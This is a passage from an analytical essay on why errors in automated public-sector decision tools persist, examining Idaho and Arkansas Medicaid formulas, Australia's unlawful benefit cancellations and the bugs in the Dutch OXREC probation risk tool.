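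Another case is thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial published in 2009 gave them to about half of its 2,500 patients. Clots formed in 10 percent of the patients with stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, while adverse events were more common with the stockings (5 percent against 1 percent). A doctor who prescribed them would have seen nine patients in ten avoid a clot and might reasonably have thought the stockings worked. She could not have found the error from experience because she had no similar patients without stockings for comparison.

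These cases weaken any argument based on the assumption that people would have noticed errors that go unnoticed in software. They do not show that human errors last longer on average, because lists of reversals, like lists of software faults, include only the errors that someone has discovered.

There is less evidence about ethicists. In a survey at one academic medical centre, *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, some staff were unwilling to call the ethics service again, partly because they found the quality of its consultants and recommendations uneven. *Ethical challenges and moral conflicts in periviability prenatal counseling* reports that clinicians who advise parents about extremely premature births sometimes give conflicting messages within the same institution. This suggests that the advice a family gets may depend on who is on duty, but it does not measure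 how far trained ethicists would differ on the same case.

Disagreement can also be useful. *Neurocritical care physicians' doubt about whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment* reports interviews with doctors at one institution who disagreed about patients with severe brain injuries. They tried to stay open to the possibility that they were wrong, and they worked towards consensus. A hospital that replaced their judgments with one program would treat patients more equally but lose some of this willingness to reconsider.

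### Finding a fault and fixing it

Mullainathan is surely right that software is easier to change than people's minds. But how long an error lasts also depends on how quickly someone notices it. In the invented hospital, the broken "lives alone" field produced 700 wrong recommendations in seven years. At that rate, a repair that took a month would add about 8 more, while noticing the fault in half the time would have prevented 350.

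Byrnes and Robinson are concerned with the time before anyone notices an error, while Mullainathan writes about what researchers can find when they have the data, so both views can be right about the same software. In the Optum case, for example, doctors who used the score did little to correct its bias, and outsiders discovered it by analysing the hospital's records.

The reply holds in practice only if someone looks for the fault, has access to the necessary code or data, knows what the right answer would have been, and can get the system changed.

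Testing can miss an error if it measures the wrong thing. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used health scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Averages can also hide errors. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the score using synthetic data modelled on the hospital's patients. After converting it into a prediction of illness, they found no detectable error overall, but it predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the patient records and too much for the rest. With the right comparison, a modest sample can be enough to find a flaw. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the biased label from 1,024 records. The committee's chairman, Wyden, said at its 2024 hearing that the flawed score had come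 into general use because "there was nobody watching" (*Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*).

Access is often harder to get than it was for Obermeyer and his colleagues, who call their dataset unusual because most such software is proprietary. Ludwig and Mullainathan include this condition when they say that algorithms are easier to audit "given access to them". An investigator can show that a score is wrong using only predictions and outcomes, without the code, but fixing it usually requires the maker's help.

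The hardest condition to meet when testing an ethics program is knowing the right answer, because outcomes rarely reveal it. Testers could still catch some errors by rerunning cases with altered details. If the advice changes when only the patient's postcode changes, they can call that a fault without knowing which answer was right. But they can vary only the details that the program records, which may not include how often staff would have to use force.

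Ludwig and Mullainathan think few people in the American market have both the means and the motive to change a system. A supplier knows more about its product than the buyer, who often cannot tell whether it works, and no rule requires trials like those new medicines must pass. They call algorithms fragile because one poor design choice can ruin the result, and they blame weak regulation for letting badly built ones into use. Mullainathan's optimism depended on "proper regulation", including stored data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors. He said in 2019 that the United States did not have such regulation.

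Ludwig and Mullainathan helped replace one such tool, which New York City had used since 2003 to advise judges on releasing defendants before trial. It showed signs of racial miscalibration and recommended release for 32 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white ones. The new tool, introduced in November 2019, recommended release for 83.9 percent of black defendants and 83.5 percent of white ones, ending a gap that had lasted for up to sixteen years. Under the new tool, judges, who were free to depart from its advice, released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than the rate for black defendants.

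## The view that institutions keep errors alive

Some writers attribute lasting errors to the organisations that buy, run and supervise software. An agency signs a long contract, has no money to check the product, and divides responsibility for it among offices that each assume another one is watching. New York's old release tool stayed in use for sixteen years, probably not because of a shortage of programmers. If these writers are right, a list of handwritten rules can stay wrong for as long as a learned model.

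Gules-Guctas, of Ohio State University, argues for this view using 71 federal and state court dockets from lawsuits contesting algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food benefits. She finds that errors arise when an agency turns a statute into computer logic, and she attributes them to flawed data, poor design choices and limits inherent in the system. She calls the errors "neither isolated glitches nor purely technical problems" because they involve law, organisation and technology at once. Repairing one wrong rule leaves in place the process that produced it, so she wants coordinated oversight of all three areas.

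Court dockets are a good source on how errors arise but a poor one on how often they occur, because they cover only people who noticed a loss and went to court. People who are overpaid because of a bug rarely sue.

Idaho's budget tool for disabled people, adopted in 2011, had several of these problems. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes how an assessor scored how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then typed the scores into software that calculated a budget. A judge later found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data, and that copying the scores made human error highly likely. Idaho knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year to keep up with costs, but didn't. It also had no procedure for checking whether the budgets met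 people's needs. Better code might have reduced the copying, but the lack of recalibration and checks was a failure of management.

Lack of money explains some of this neglect. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes underfunded American agencies that automated mainly to contain costs. Their systems lacked audit trails, which made it hard to work out why someone had lost a benefit. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) blame decades of denying agencies the legal flexibility and technical resources to modernise.

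Contracts can also make a system hard to abandon. According to KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, the consulting firm Deloitte has since 2006 run Michigan's eligibility system for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The contracts are worth roughly $768 million, and at least 25 states have hired the firm to build or run benefit systems. Michigan's system has wrongly denied coverage to people with disabilities. After twenty years with one supplier, a state may find it easier to tolerate errors than to switch suppliers.

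### Arkansas's home-care formula

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has served as an alderman in the small town of Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and changing position. His parents provide this care, and Medicaid paid for 56 hours of it a week until the state adopted a formula that reduced his hours to 32. Brown and colleagues write that his condition had not changed and that the family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home.

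Nurses had used their own judgment to set these hours for about 17 years, according to a case summary by the legal database midpage (2017). From January 2016, software placed each person in a "resource utilization group" based on diagnoses and answers to a questionnaire. Each group came with a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could no longer change.

The Markup (2020) reports that the company implementing the tool failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Advocates discovered this deployment bug only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued.

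Until then the bug was easy to overlook, because the state had expected the new formula to change people's hours, and cuts caused by the coding mistake looked just like intended ones. A spokesperson explained the changes by calling the new assessment "much more objective".

In The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, says he advises states to exempt existing recipients or change their care gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the results. He says Arkansas officials ignored this advice, and he calls what they did "really stupid". He is less bothered that most people cannot follow the formula, since his washing machine isn't simple either. But a washing machine's owner can tell whether it works by checking that the shirts are clean, while Ledgerwood could see that 32 hours were too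 few but could not tell whether a coding mistake was to blame.

The claimants alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, the same percentage that Ledgerwood lost. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted rules for it. He did so because the department had not given the public adequate notice, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). That reasoning would have barred even a flawless formula, and the department could have kept using the faulty one if it had announced it properly.

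The department obtained an emergency rule the same week and kept using the formula. Griffen held it in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The claimants' lawyers write in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the state stopped using the formula after 2018. Under its replacement, the state found 30 percent of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyers say they had told the state more than twenty times that this was illegal.

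### Australia's cancelled payments

Australians on unemployment benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. A person who misses one without a valid reason can get a demerit. After five demerits, and a check on whether the tasks are within their abilities, they may enter a "penalty zone". A third failure there without a reasonable excuse leads to their benefits being cancelled, and they lose four weeks' income and have to apply again.

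Until April 2022 the law required officials to cancel the payment at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But nobody changed the software, so it kept cancelling the payment as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, as it had since 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, explains how this happened in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

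The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy for the system, and Services Australia pays the benefits. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" from the draft and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

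Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, but could not show that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia's reviewers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Parliament had also ordered DEWR to draw up safeguards for digital services, but more than three years later it had not done so.

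Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice about it, received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them in September, but concluded that after the March draft DEWR knew enough to act without delay.

By then, 985 unlawful cancellations had affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but 16 percent of the people using the service. If the cancellations came at a steady rate of about 36 a month, roughly 350 would have come after the first warning, and well over 100 after the draft advice.

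By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. DEWR offered this money only to people who, in its judgment, would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances. People who disagreed, or who had lost more than the benefit itself, had to supply information about events up to three years old. The Ombudsman found this unfair and unreasonable because the agencies had made the mistake.

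A lawful replacement is taking longer still. Duggan (2026), DEWR's secretary, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations will stay paused until the department has safeguards in place, including human involvement in key decisions. This is expected in early 2027, almost five years after the law changed. DEWR could stop the cancellations as soon as it decided to, but the human judgment the new law called for takes staff, training and money.

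Another fault in the same system may have affected many more people. People whose payments are on hold have four weeks to get back in touch, but the software started counting too early and cut this period by about two days. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers such cancellations from December 2020 onwards. Before the department paused cancellations under the four-week rule, they numbered more than 80,000 a year, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The lost two days will not have mattered in every case. The cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026.

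### Unseen and tolerated errors

An error is unseen while nobody who could stop it knows about it. It is tolerated once such a person knows and leaves it in use. The time it lasts is then

time in use = time unseen + time tolerated

For the 985 Australian cancellations, this period was about 17 months plus almost 10 more. Institutions tolerated many of the cost-based health scores for more than four years.

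Better monitoring shortens only the time before an institution notices an error. How long the institution then tolerates the error depends largely on who bears the consequences of the delay. The Ombudsman wrote that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers rather than taking it on itself.

Officials have some reason to hesitate. In February 2025 Natalie James, then DEWR's secretary, had real concerns about the rest of the compliance system but declined to suspend it. "I can't not administer the Act," James told senators, according to InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts*. An official who switches off a lawful system on suspicion alone also fails in a duty. That duty could justify a few weeks of checking, but hardly the roughly four months between the draft advice and the pause.

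Sometimes people see a fault without understanding the harm it does. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found that the software was keeping people in the penalty zone too long. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) attributes their misjudgment of its effect to the pandemic, when job seekers' obligations were on hold. Staff recognised the effect only in July 2023. Their August repair created a new fault that affected another 73 people, on top of the 1,165 affected by the original defects. DEWR repaid about 1,280 people a total of A$1.23 million for these and a related fault.

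People at headquarters can also tolerate an error that front-line staff don't see. While DEWR discussed the draft advice, officials at Services Australia kept recording failures, presumably unaware that the cancellations that followed might be unlawful.

### Who found the errors

| Fault | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho's unrepresentative data | Claimants' lawyers, through a lawsuit | The state agreed to improve the tool |
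| Arkansas's handling of diabetes and cerebral palsy | Claimants' advocates, during a lawsuit | The state dropped the formula after 2018 |
| Australia's automatic cancellations | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | DEWR paused them almost ten months later |
| Australia's overlong stays in the penalty zone | DEWR's IT staff | A repair three years later, which caused a new fault |

No front-line official appears among the people who found the defects. DEWR's technical staff found one that they could check against a written specification, and lawyers found the one that required reading the statute. The auditor Deloitte, which examined the Australian software for the government, did not report until June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

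Claimants are often the first to know that something is wrong. In 2011 and 2012, Richard Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, took many calls from people whose benefits had shrunk and who did not know why. Each caller knew only about their own case, but Eppink had heard about enough cases to suspect a common cause.

Gules-Guctas (2023), in *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, finds that claimants judge an automated decision by their past experience and see it as an anomaly. Ledgerwood knew that 32 hours was wrong because he had been getting 56. Someone who first applied in 2017 would have had no earlier figure for comparison, so complaints about an unchanged faulty rule may decline as new claimants replace old ones. She also finds that redress depends on persistence and on whether claimants can bring a due process claim, based on the right to notice and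 a fair chance to contest a decision.

### Why appeals can leave the rule in place

Suppose a faulty rule wrongly cuts the benefits of 1,000 people. Fifty of them appeal and 40 win. The other 960 still receive too little, and the rule will wrongly cut more people's benefits next year. That many successful appeals should alarm anyone who counts them, but many agencies may not assign anyone to do so.

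Officials can reverse many decisions without finding the fault in a system. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the penalty zone and rejected 27 percent of them, about 4,900, after talking to the person. Throughout that period, the software was cancelling payments unlawfully. The officials were asking whether each person had a reasonable excuse, and no answer could reveal that the law now required them to ask a further question. The letters to people who lost their payments were no more useful. The Ombudsman found that the standard letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right of review in small print.

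Lawsuits can challenge the rule itself. The Idaho case became a class action for more than 4,000 people. In Arkansas, the Supreme Court held that claimants could challenge the formula without first going through individual appeals. Had it ruled otherwise, some claimants might have won back their hours and dropped the matter, and the coding mistake might have stayed hidden. But lawsuits are slow. Idaho's claimants sued in 2012, and the judge issued findings about the data in 2016. Brown and colleagues also warn that the relief can be temporary.

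### A rival to the authority argument, or its missing premise?

Byrnes and Robinson need to explain why staff who must follow a wrong recommendation would not report it, and the Idaho case offers one explanation. Eppink told The Verge that the people who heard appeals there felt they had neither the power nor the knowledge to challenge the formula's results. An agency that had explained the formula to them and asked them to report odd results could have kept its decisions binding and still learned of the fault.

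Arkansas made the formula's result binding, which removed a possible source of warnings. Before that, a nurse who thought Ledgerwood needed 56 hours could give him 56. If nurses had been able to override the formula, repeated overrides for people with cerebral palsy might have pointed to the mistake.

The Australian case fits the authority argument less well. Officials were following a process that had been lawful for years, and a paper manual that still had the word "must" in it could have led them to the same cancellations. Binding authority also cannot explain the delay after September 2023, because DEWR had the power to stop the system and had received a warning.

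The two views also differ about what would help. If authority is the main cause, errors should not last as long where staff are free to override the software. On the institutional view, that freedom will do little unless somebody collects the overrides and acts on them. The Optum score supports the institutional view, because its error persisted even though doctors were free to override it.

But the institutional view is hard to prove wrong. After any long-lasting error, an investigator can find an unfunded check or an unclear division of responsibility, but agencies that fix their errors quickly may well have the same defects. Court records and Ombudsman's investigations start from failures, so they leave those agencies out. A fair test would compare how long errors lasted in agencies with similar budgets and contracts, some using binding systems and others advisory ones. The cases in Idaho,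 Arkansas and Australia don't allow this comparison, because all three combined binding software with weak checks.

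## The faulty Dutch probation risk tool, 2018–2026

Dutch probation officers could disagree with their risk software if they gave reasons, so they had more freedom than nurses in Arkansas had. Even so, the software produced wrong scores for about seven years before anyone noticed.

OXREC, short for Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence. The three Dutch probation organisations introduced it in 2018 to help them advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), concludes that the organisations had never applied the tool correctly. The inspectors found a training-data gap and three deployment bugs.

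### From thirteen answers to a label

An officer collects records, talks to the person and works through a questionnaire on nine subjects, including housing, money and addiction. The officer then enters thirteen characteristics into OXREC: sex, age, time spent in prison, whether the current offence was violent, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems.

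The software estimates the probability of any new offence and of a violent offence, within one year and within two. It labels the two-year risk of any new offence "low" below 30 percent, "medium" from 30 to 50 percent and "high" above that. For violent offences, the limits are 10 and 30 percent. Officers used the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

Each characteristic adds points to a total or subtracts them, and a formula turns the total into a probability:

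risk = 1 − S^exp(k × T)

T is the person's total. S is the share of people with a total of zero who are expected not to reoffend, and k scales the differences between people. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives separate Dutch values for prisoners and for people outside prison, who reoffend less. The last column of the table applies these values to someone with a total of zero.

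| Two-year prediction | S | k | Risk when T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence, prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% (high) |
| Any offence, non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% (medium) |
| Violent offence, prisoners | 0.7810 | 0.7644 | 21.9% (medium) |
| Violent offence, non-prisoners | 0.8166 | 0.6884 | 18.3% (medium) |

### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted the tool's points to the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation officers applied them to prisoners, convicted people who had never been in prison, and suspects who had not yet been convicted.

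Before the launch, the probation service asked the developers to test OXREC on Dutch data. They used the records of 9,072 former prisoners and 6,329 people outside prison, all assessed in 2011 or 2012. Within two years, 44 percent of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the Swedish ones, so the original formula predicted far too many offences. The tool was also worse at distinguishing people who went on to commit a violent offence from those who did not. Given one person from each group, it scored the violent offender higher about 76 percent of the time in Sweden and 68 percent in the Netherlands, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

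The developers responded by recalibrating the tool, changing S and k but keeping the Swedish points. Recalibration corrects the average for a whole group but not the weight of one characteristic relative to another. If drug misuse matters less in Rotterdam than in Malmö, the Dutch formula still gives it the same relative weight as the Swedish one. Fazel and colleagues considered recalibration sufficient, and they aimed to test the tool, not to build a new one. They warned that a new model may be necessary where the effects of individual characteristics are very different. The inspectors think the service should have had the tool retrained, either then or, later, with the data it had collected since 2018.

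The gap is narrower than "Swedish prisoners" suggests, because the Dutch test also included people outside prison and used a separate formula for them. But everyone in that group had at least one previous conviction, and neither the Swedish nor the Dutch data included people suspected of a first offence.

The Dutch records also did not show who had a severe mental illness such as psychosis, which was a separate input in the Swedish model. For their test, the developers therefore set it to "absent" for everybody, because it was rare (3 percent of the Swedish prisoners). This does little harm in a test on thousands of people, because recalibration corrects for the effect on the average. The probation service then used the same assumption in software that scores people one at a time. An officer who knew that a man had psychosis could not enter it, and the software underestimated the man's risk,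 at least for violent offences.

The service deliberately left out immigrant status, since using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75 percent of the points for being an immigrant, which was the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners. This lowers every total for general reoffending by 0.04, which hardly matters. But the points for all the other characteristics were fitted with immigrant status in the model, and the inspectors point out that removing a variable properly requires refitting them all.

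Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid also found that eleven of the thirteen characteristics were defined differently in the Swedish data and in Dutch practice. In the Swedish data, for example, a person had a job if they did paid work for at least four hours a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. The developers had used rough substitutes in their test, such as "drinking a lot" for an alcohol disorder, and recommended more precise definitions for real use. They therefore expected the tool to do better in practice than in their test, but the service did not collect the evidence needed to check this.

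### Two formulas the wrong way round

The most serious bug swapped two formulas, so the software applied the prisoners' formula to people outside prison and the other formula to prisoners. As the table shows, a non-prisoner with a total of zero should have had a 43.9 percent risk of reoffending and the label "medium", but the software gave 55.5 percent and "high". For a prisoner with the same total, it underestimated the risk, leaving aside the points for time served, which only the prisoners' formula counts. The swap affected predictions of violent reoffending less because the two formulas for it are more similar.

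The second bug partly hid the first. The software classed anyone who had been in prison for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, it then gave these people the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. In the developers' Dutch sample, 76 percent of the prisoners had served less than six months, so the two mistakes cancelled out for about three in four prisoners.

A test of ranking would have largely missed the swap, as it would the imagined mistake in ADNEX, because people within each group stay in almost the same order. Comparing predicted with actual reoffending would have revealed more. So would checking the tool's score for one invented person by hand, which was possible because the formulas had been public since 2019.

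The third bug was a wrong constant. Drug misuse should have added 0.571 points to the total for general reoffending, but the software added 0.512. Even if it began as a typo, this is a deployment bug, because it affected every drug user.

On its own it did very little. The total is 0.059 too low, so for a prisoner the exponent in the formula shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.8604 × 0.059) = 0.95. Take a drug user whose correct risk is 50 percent:

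1 − 0.50^0.95 = 0.48

The software would show 48 percent. Only drug users with a correct risk between 50 and about 52 percent would lose the label "high", and only those between 30 and about 31 percent would drop from "medium" to "low". An officer could not notice an error this small by talking to people.

### How many labels were wrong?

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran a simulation that calculated each risk twice, once with the published formulas and once the way the probation service's software did, with the bugs and without the two omitted characteristics.

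| Type of reoffending | Correct label | Label too low | Label too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The software underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75 percent of the simulated cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated the risk, it did so by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points.

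The 21 percent is a share of simulated cases, so the true share of wrong labels could be well above or below it. According to the second annex to the full report, the simulated cases are all the possible combinations of answers, more than 2.9 million of them, and each counts once. Women therefore make up half of the simulated cases, although they were 6 percent of the prisoners and 12 percent of the others in the Dutch sample. This makes it unreliable to multiply 21 percent by 43,500 and conclude that about 9,000 people a year got the wrong label. Readers could get that impression from the inspectors' press release, because Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) describes a wrong assessment in roughly a quarter of the recommendations.

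The direction of the errors is uncertain. The ANP news agency story *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* reported that the tool often set the risk too low, and one member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had got out early because of it. The 2011–2012 sample suggests the opposite. It contains 6,329 people outside prison, whose scores the swap would raise, and 1,962 prisoners who had served six months or more, whose scores it would lower. If later caseloads were similar, the swap gave about half of all people the wrong formula and raised three scores for every one it lowered. The other faults complicate this, but for general reoffending they are mostly small. The more common error may therefore have been to overstate the risk of people who had never been in prison.

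The simulation also counts a label as correct whenever it matches the published formula. It does not measure the harm done by old Swedish data or altered definitions, so a "correct" label can still be a poor guide to what the person will do.

### What the officers saw

Officers had to complete OXREC for every suspect or convicted person they assessed. It was the last step before their final judgment, which they had to enter immediately after the software displayed the score. The software also copied the percentage and the label into the report automatically, so an officer who disagreed could not simply leave them out.

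Officially, the officer's judgment came first, and training material described OXREC as a supplement that officers could depart from. But a training podcast told them not to push the tool aside, because their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought a risk was medium when the tool had labelled it low should check whether the score was only a point or two from "medium" and adjust their professional judgment accordingly.

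That second piece of advice is partly reasonable, since a score of 29 percent hardly contradicts a verdict of "medium". But officers who follow it learn to settle a disagreement by looking more closely at the score, which the swap alone could move by more than ten points.

The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that OXREC counted as much as their own assessment, that they had to think and explain less because of it, and that it could decide doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. Five people are too few to show how common either view was.

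In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final verdict matched OXREC's label in 78 percent of cases. This figure does not show how often officers deferred to the tool, because two competent assessors with the same file will often agree, and nobody recorded what the officers would have concluded without the score. An earlier VU Amsterdam study cited by the inspectors found that OXREC and criminal history had the most influence on the final verdict on general reoffending, though it did not describe the tool as decisive. For violent reoffending, OXREC was the strongest factor.

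Officers disagreed with the tool in the other 22 percent of cases, roughly 9,500 a year. If they had often found the scores of people outside prison too high, a tally of disagreements by type of case might have pointed to the swap. Individual officers had little information for judging a score, because the software did not show them how many points each characteristic contributed and they had not learned enough about the tool to know when it was less reliable.

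Officers also rarely found out whether the people they had assessed reoffended. The probation service knew this and introduced OXREC partly to give them feedback, in the form of objective information about similar people. As a result, officers spent seven years checking their judgment against a faulty tool. An officer who had sensibly rated a first-time offender as medium risk might see a "high" rating from OXREC and conclude that she had been too lenient.

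This partly supports Byrnes and Robinson. Officers did not have to follow OXREC's score, but the service required them to use the tool, asked them for reasons when they disagreed with it, and discouraged them in training from trusting their own judgment. Yet even complete freedom to ignore the score would not have helped officers discover that two formulas had been swapped.

### The criticism of 2020

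In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch legal journal that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. Some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a neighbourhood score can partly reveal a person's ethnicity. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither explained why the neighbourhood score could not also stand in for ethnicity.

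Two years later, the developers gave a fuller defence in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022). They pointed out that each step on the ten-step neighbourhood scale raised the rate of reoffending by only 3 percent, and that adjusting for immigrant status did not change this. However, that increase compounds to about 30 percent over the nine steps between the best and worst neighbourhoods. The developers also argued that the Dutch test showed no systematic overestimation of risk, but acknowledged that a separate check by ethnic group would be needed to be certain.

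Their evidence concerned the published formulas. By then the probation service had been using different ones for four years, so a test of the published formulas could not detect the swap.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had taken no steps after 2020 to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. For instance, it had not compared the tool's quality with and without the neighbourhood score. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, neighbourhood and income are likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and an organisation may use them only under strict conditions. The inspectors concluded that the service did not meet these conditions.

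Van Dijck had not alleged a coding error, so the service could have answered him thoroughly and still missed the bugs. But a serious answer would have involved recalculating real scores with and without the neighbourhood, and anyone who did that from the published formulas might well have wondered why their results did not match the tool's.

### How the inspectors found the bugs

The inspectors investigated the probation service between January and October 2025. They compared OXREC's source code and design document with the published research. The code's version history showed that all three bugs had been there since 2018.

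Mullainathan could fairly cite this as an example of how well software can be audited. The inspectors could establish exactly what was wrong and since when, which they could not have done for the private habits of several hundred officers. The developers had also published all the formulas needed to check the code, but this did not help until someone with access to the code compared the two.

At the probation service, no single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered over three organisations, and there were too few software tests to catch the mistakes. This fits the institutional view. However, the same organisations also used three tools for sex offenders under the same weak oversight, and the inspectors found no coding errors in those, although the software lacked the combined score that the manuals call for. Those tools only add up whole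 points, while OXREC uses a more complicated formula. Poor supervision left OXREC's bugs in place, but the formula's complexity probably made them more likely to occur.

### From the warning to the pause

In July 2025 the inspectors told the boards of the three organisations their findings so far and pointed out the risks of using OXREC. The service stopped using it on 12 February 2026, the day the report became public. If officers kept using it at the usual rate, they used it about 25,000 more times in those seven months.

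Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, reports that the service corrected the swap in the autumn of 2025. The ministry also mentions "a few" other adjustments without listing them and promises a complete check of the software before anyone uses OXREC again.

The order of repairs matters because two of the bugs had been cancelling each other out. If the service corrected the swap but still classed short-stay prisoners as non-prisoners, those prisoners would get the wrong formula for the first time, and the estimated risk for one with a total of zero would fall from 55.5 to 43.9 percent. It is not publicly known whether this happened. Australia's employment department created a new fault in much the same way when it repaired its penalty zone.

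When asked why the tool had not been stopped sooner, the state secretary for justice answered that a pause affects many officers' daily work and that new working arrangements took time (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs*, 2026). The replacement is fairly simple. Officers make the same structured assessment without the score, and a colleague reviews it. It is hard to see why that needed seven months, though an abrupt stop could have delayed reports that courts were waiting for. The inspectors had recommended suspending OXREC if it could not be repaired quickly, but they had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work. The service had told them the effects would be very damaging.

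The ministry wants officers to use OXREC again once the improvements are complete, because it thinks the tool improves efficiency and consistency. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

### The missing evidence on advice and sentences

A wrong risk label does harm only if it affects a decision. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal briefing, acknowledges that probation advice can affect whether a suspect stays in custody before trial and which sentence a court imposes. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC estimate, always for general reoffending, the prediction with the larger errors. The total is probably higher, because only some Dutch judgments appear online. But a judge who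 mentions a score may have given it little weight, and the inspectors did not study how the scores influenced advice or sentences.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably punished more harshly because of the algorithms' estimates. The state secretary answered no in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), but this is weak reassurance because nobody had looked for such cases. The ministry maintains that looking would be futile, since the advice always rests on a human judgment that no one can reconstruct afterwards.

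Nobody can establish what an officer would have written in a particular case in 2021 if the screen had shown "medium" instead of "high". But the inspectors remarked that the service could have retrained OXREC on data collected since 2018, which suggests that the old answers still exist. If so, the service could run them through the correct formulas and count how many people were rated too high and how many too low.

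Researchers could also estimate how much the labels mattered by comparing people who scored 49 percent with people who scored 51 percent. The two groups are nearly alike, but officers saw "medium" for one and "high" for the other. If the officers' verdicts differ sharply between the groups, the label was influencing them. Comparing custody and sentences in the same way would show whether the influence reached the courts.

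## Case types missing from the training data

A programmer can find a swapped formula by reading the code, but the code doesn't reveal a gap in the training data. A formula fitted to Swedish prisoners still runs normally on a Dutch first-time suspect. To find the gap, someone has to know which types of case the data lack.

Missing case types sometimes turn up in the records once a system is in use, and the next version can then handle them better. But the system's own recommendations can also keep the data needed to fill the gap from ever existing.

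### How a type goes missing

Suppose a type of case makes up a fraction p of all cases, and developers draw n training cases at random. Each draw misses the type with probability 1 − p, so the chance that every draw misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

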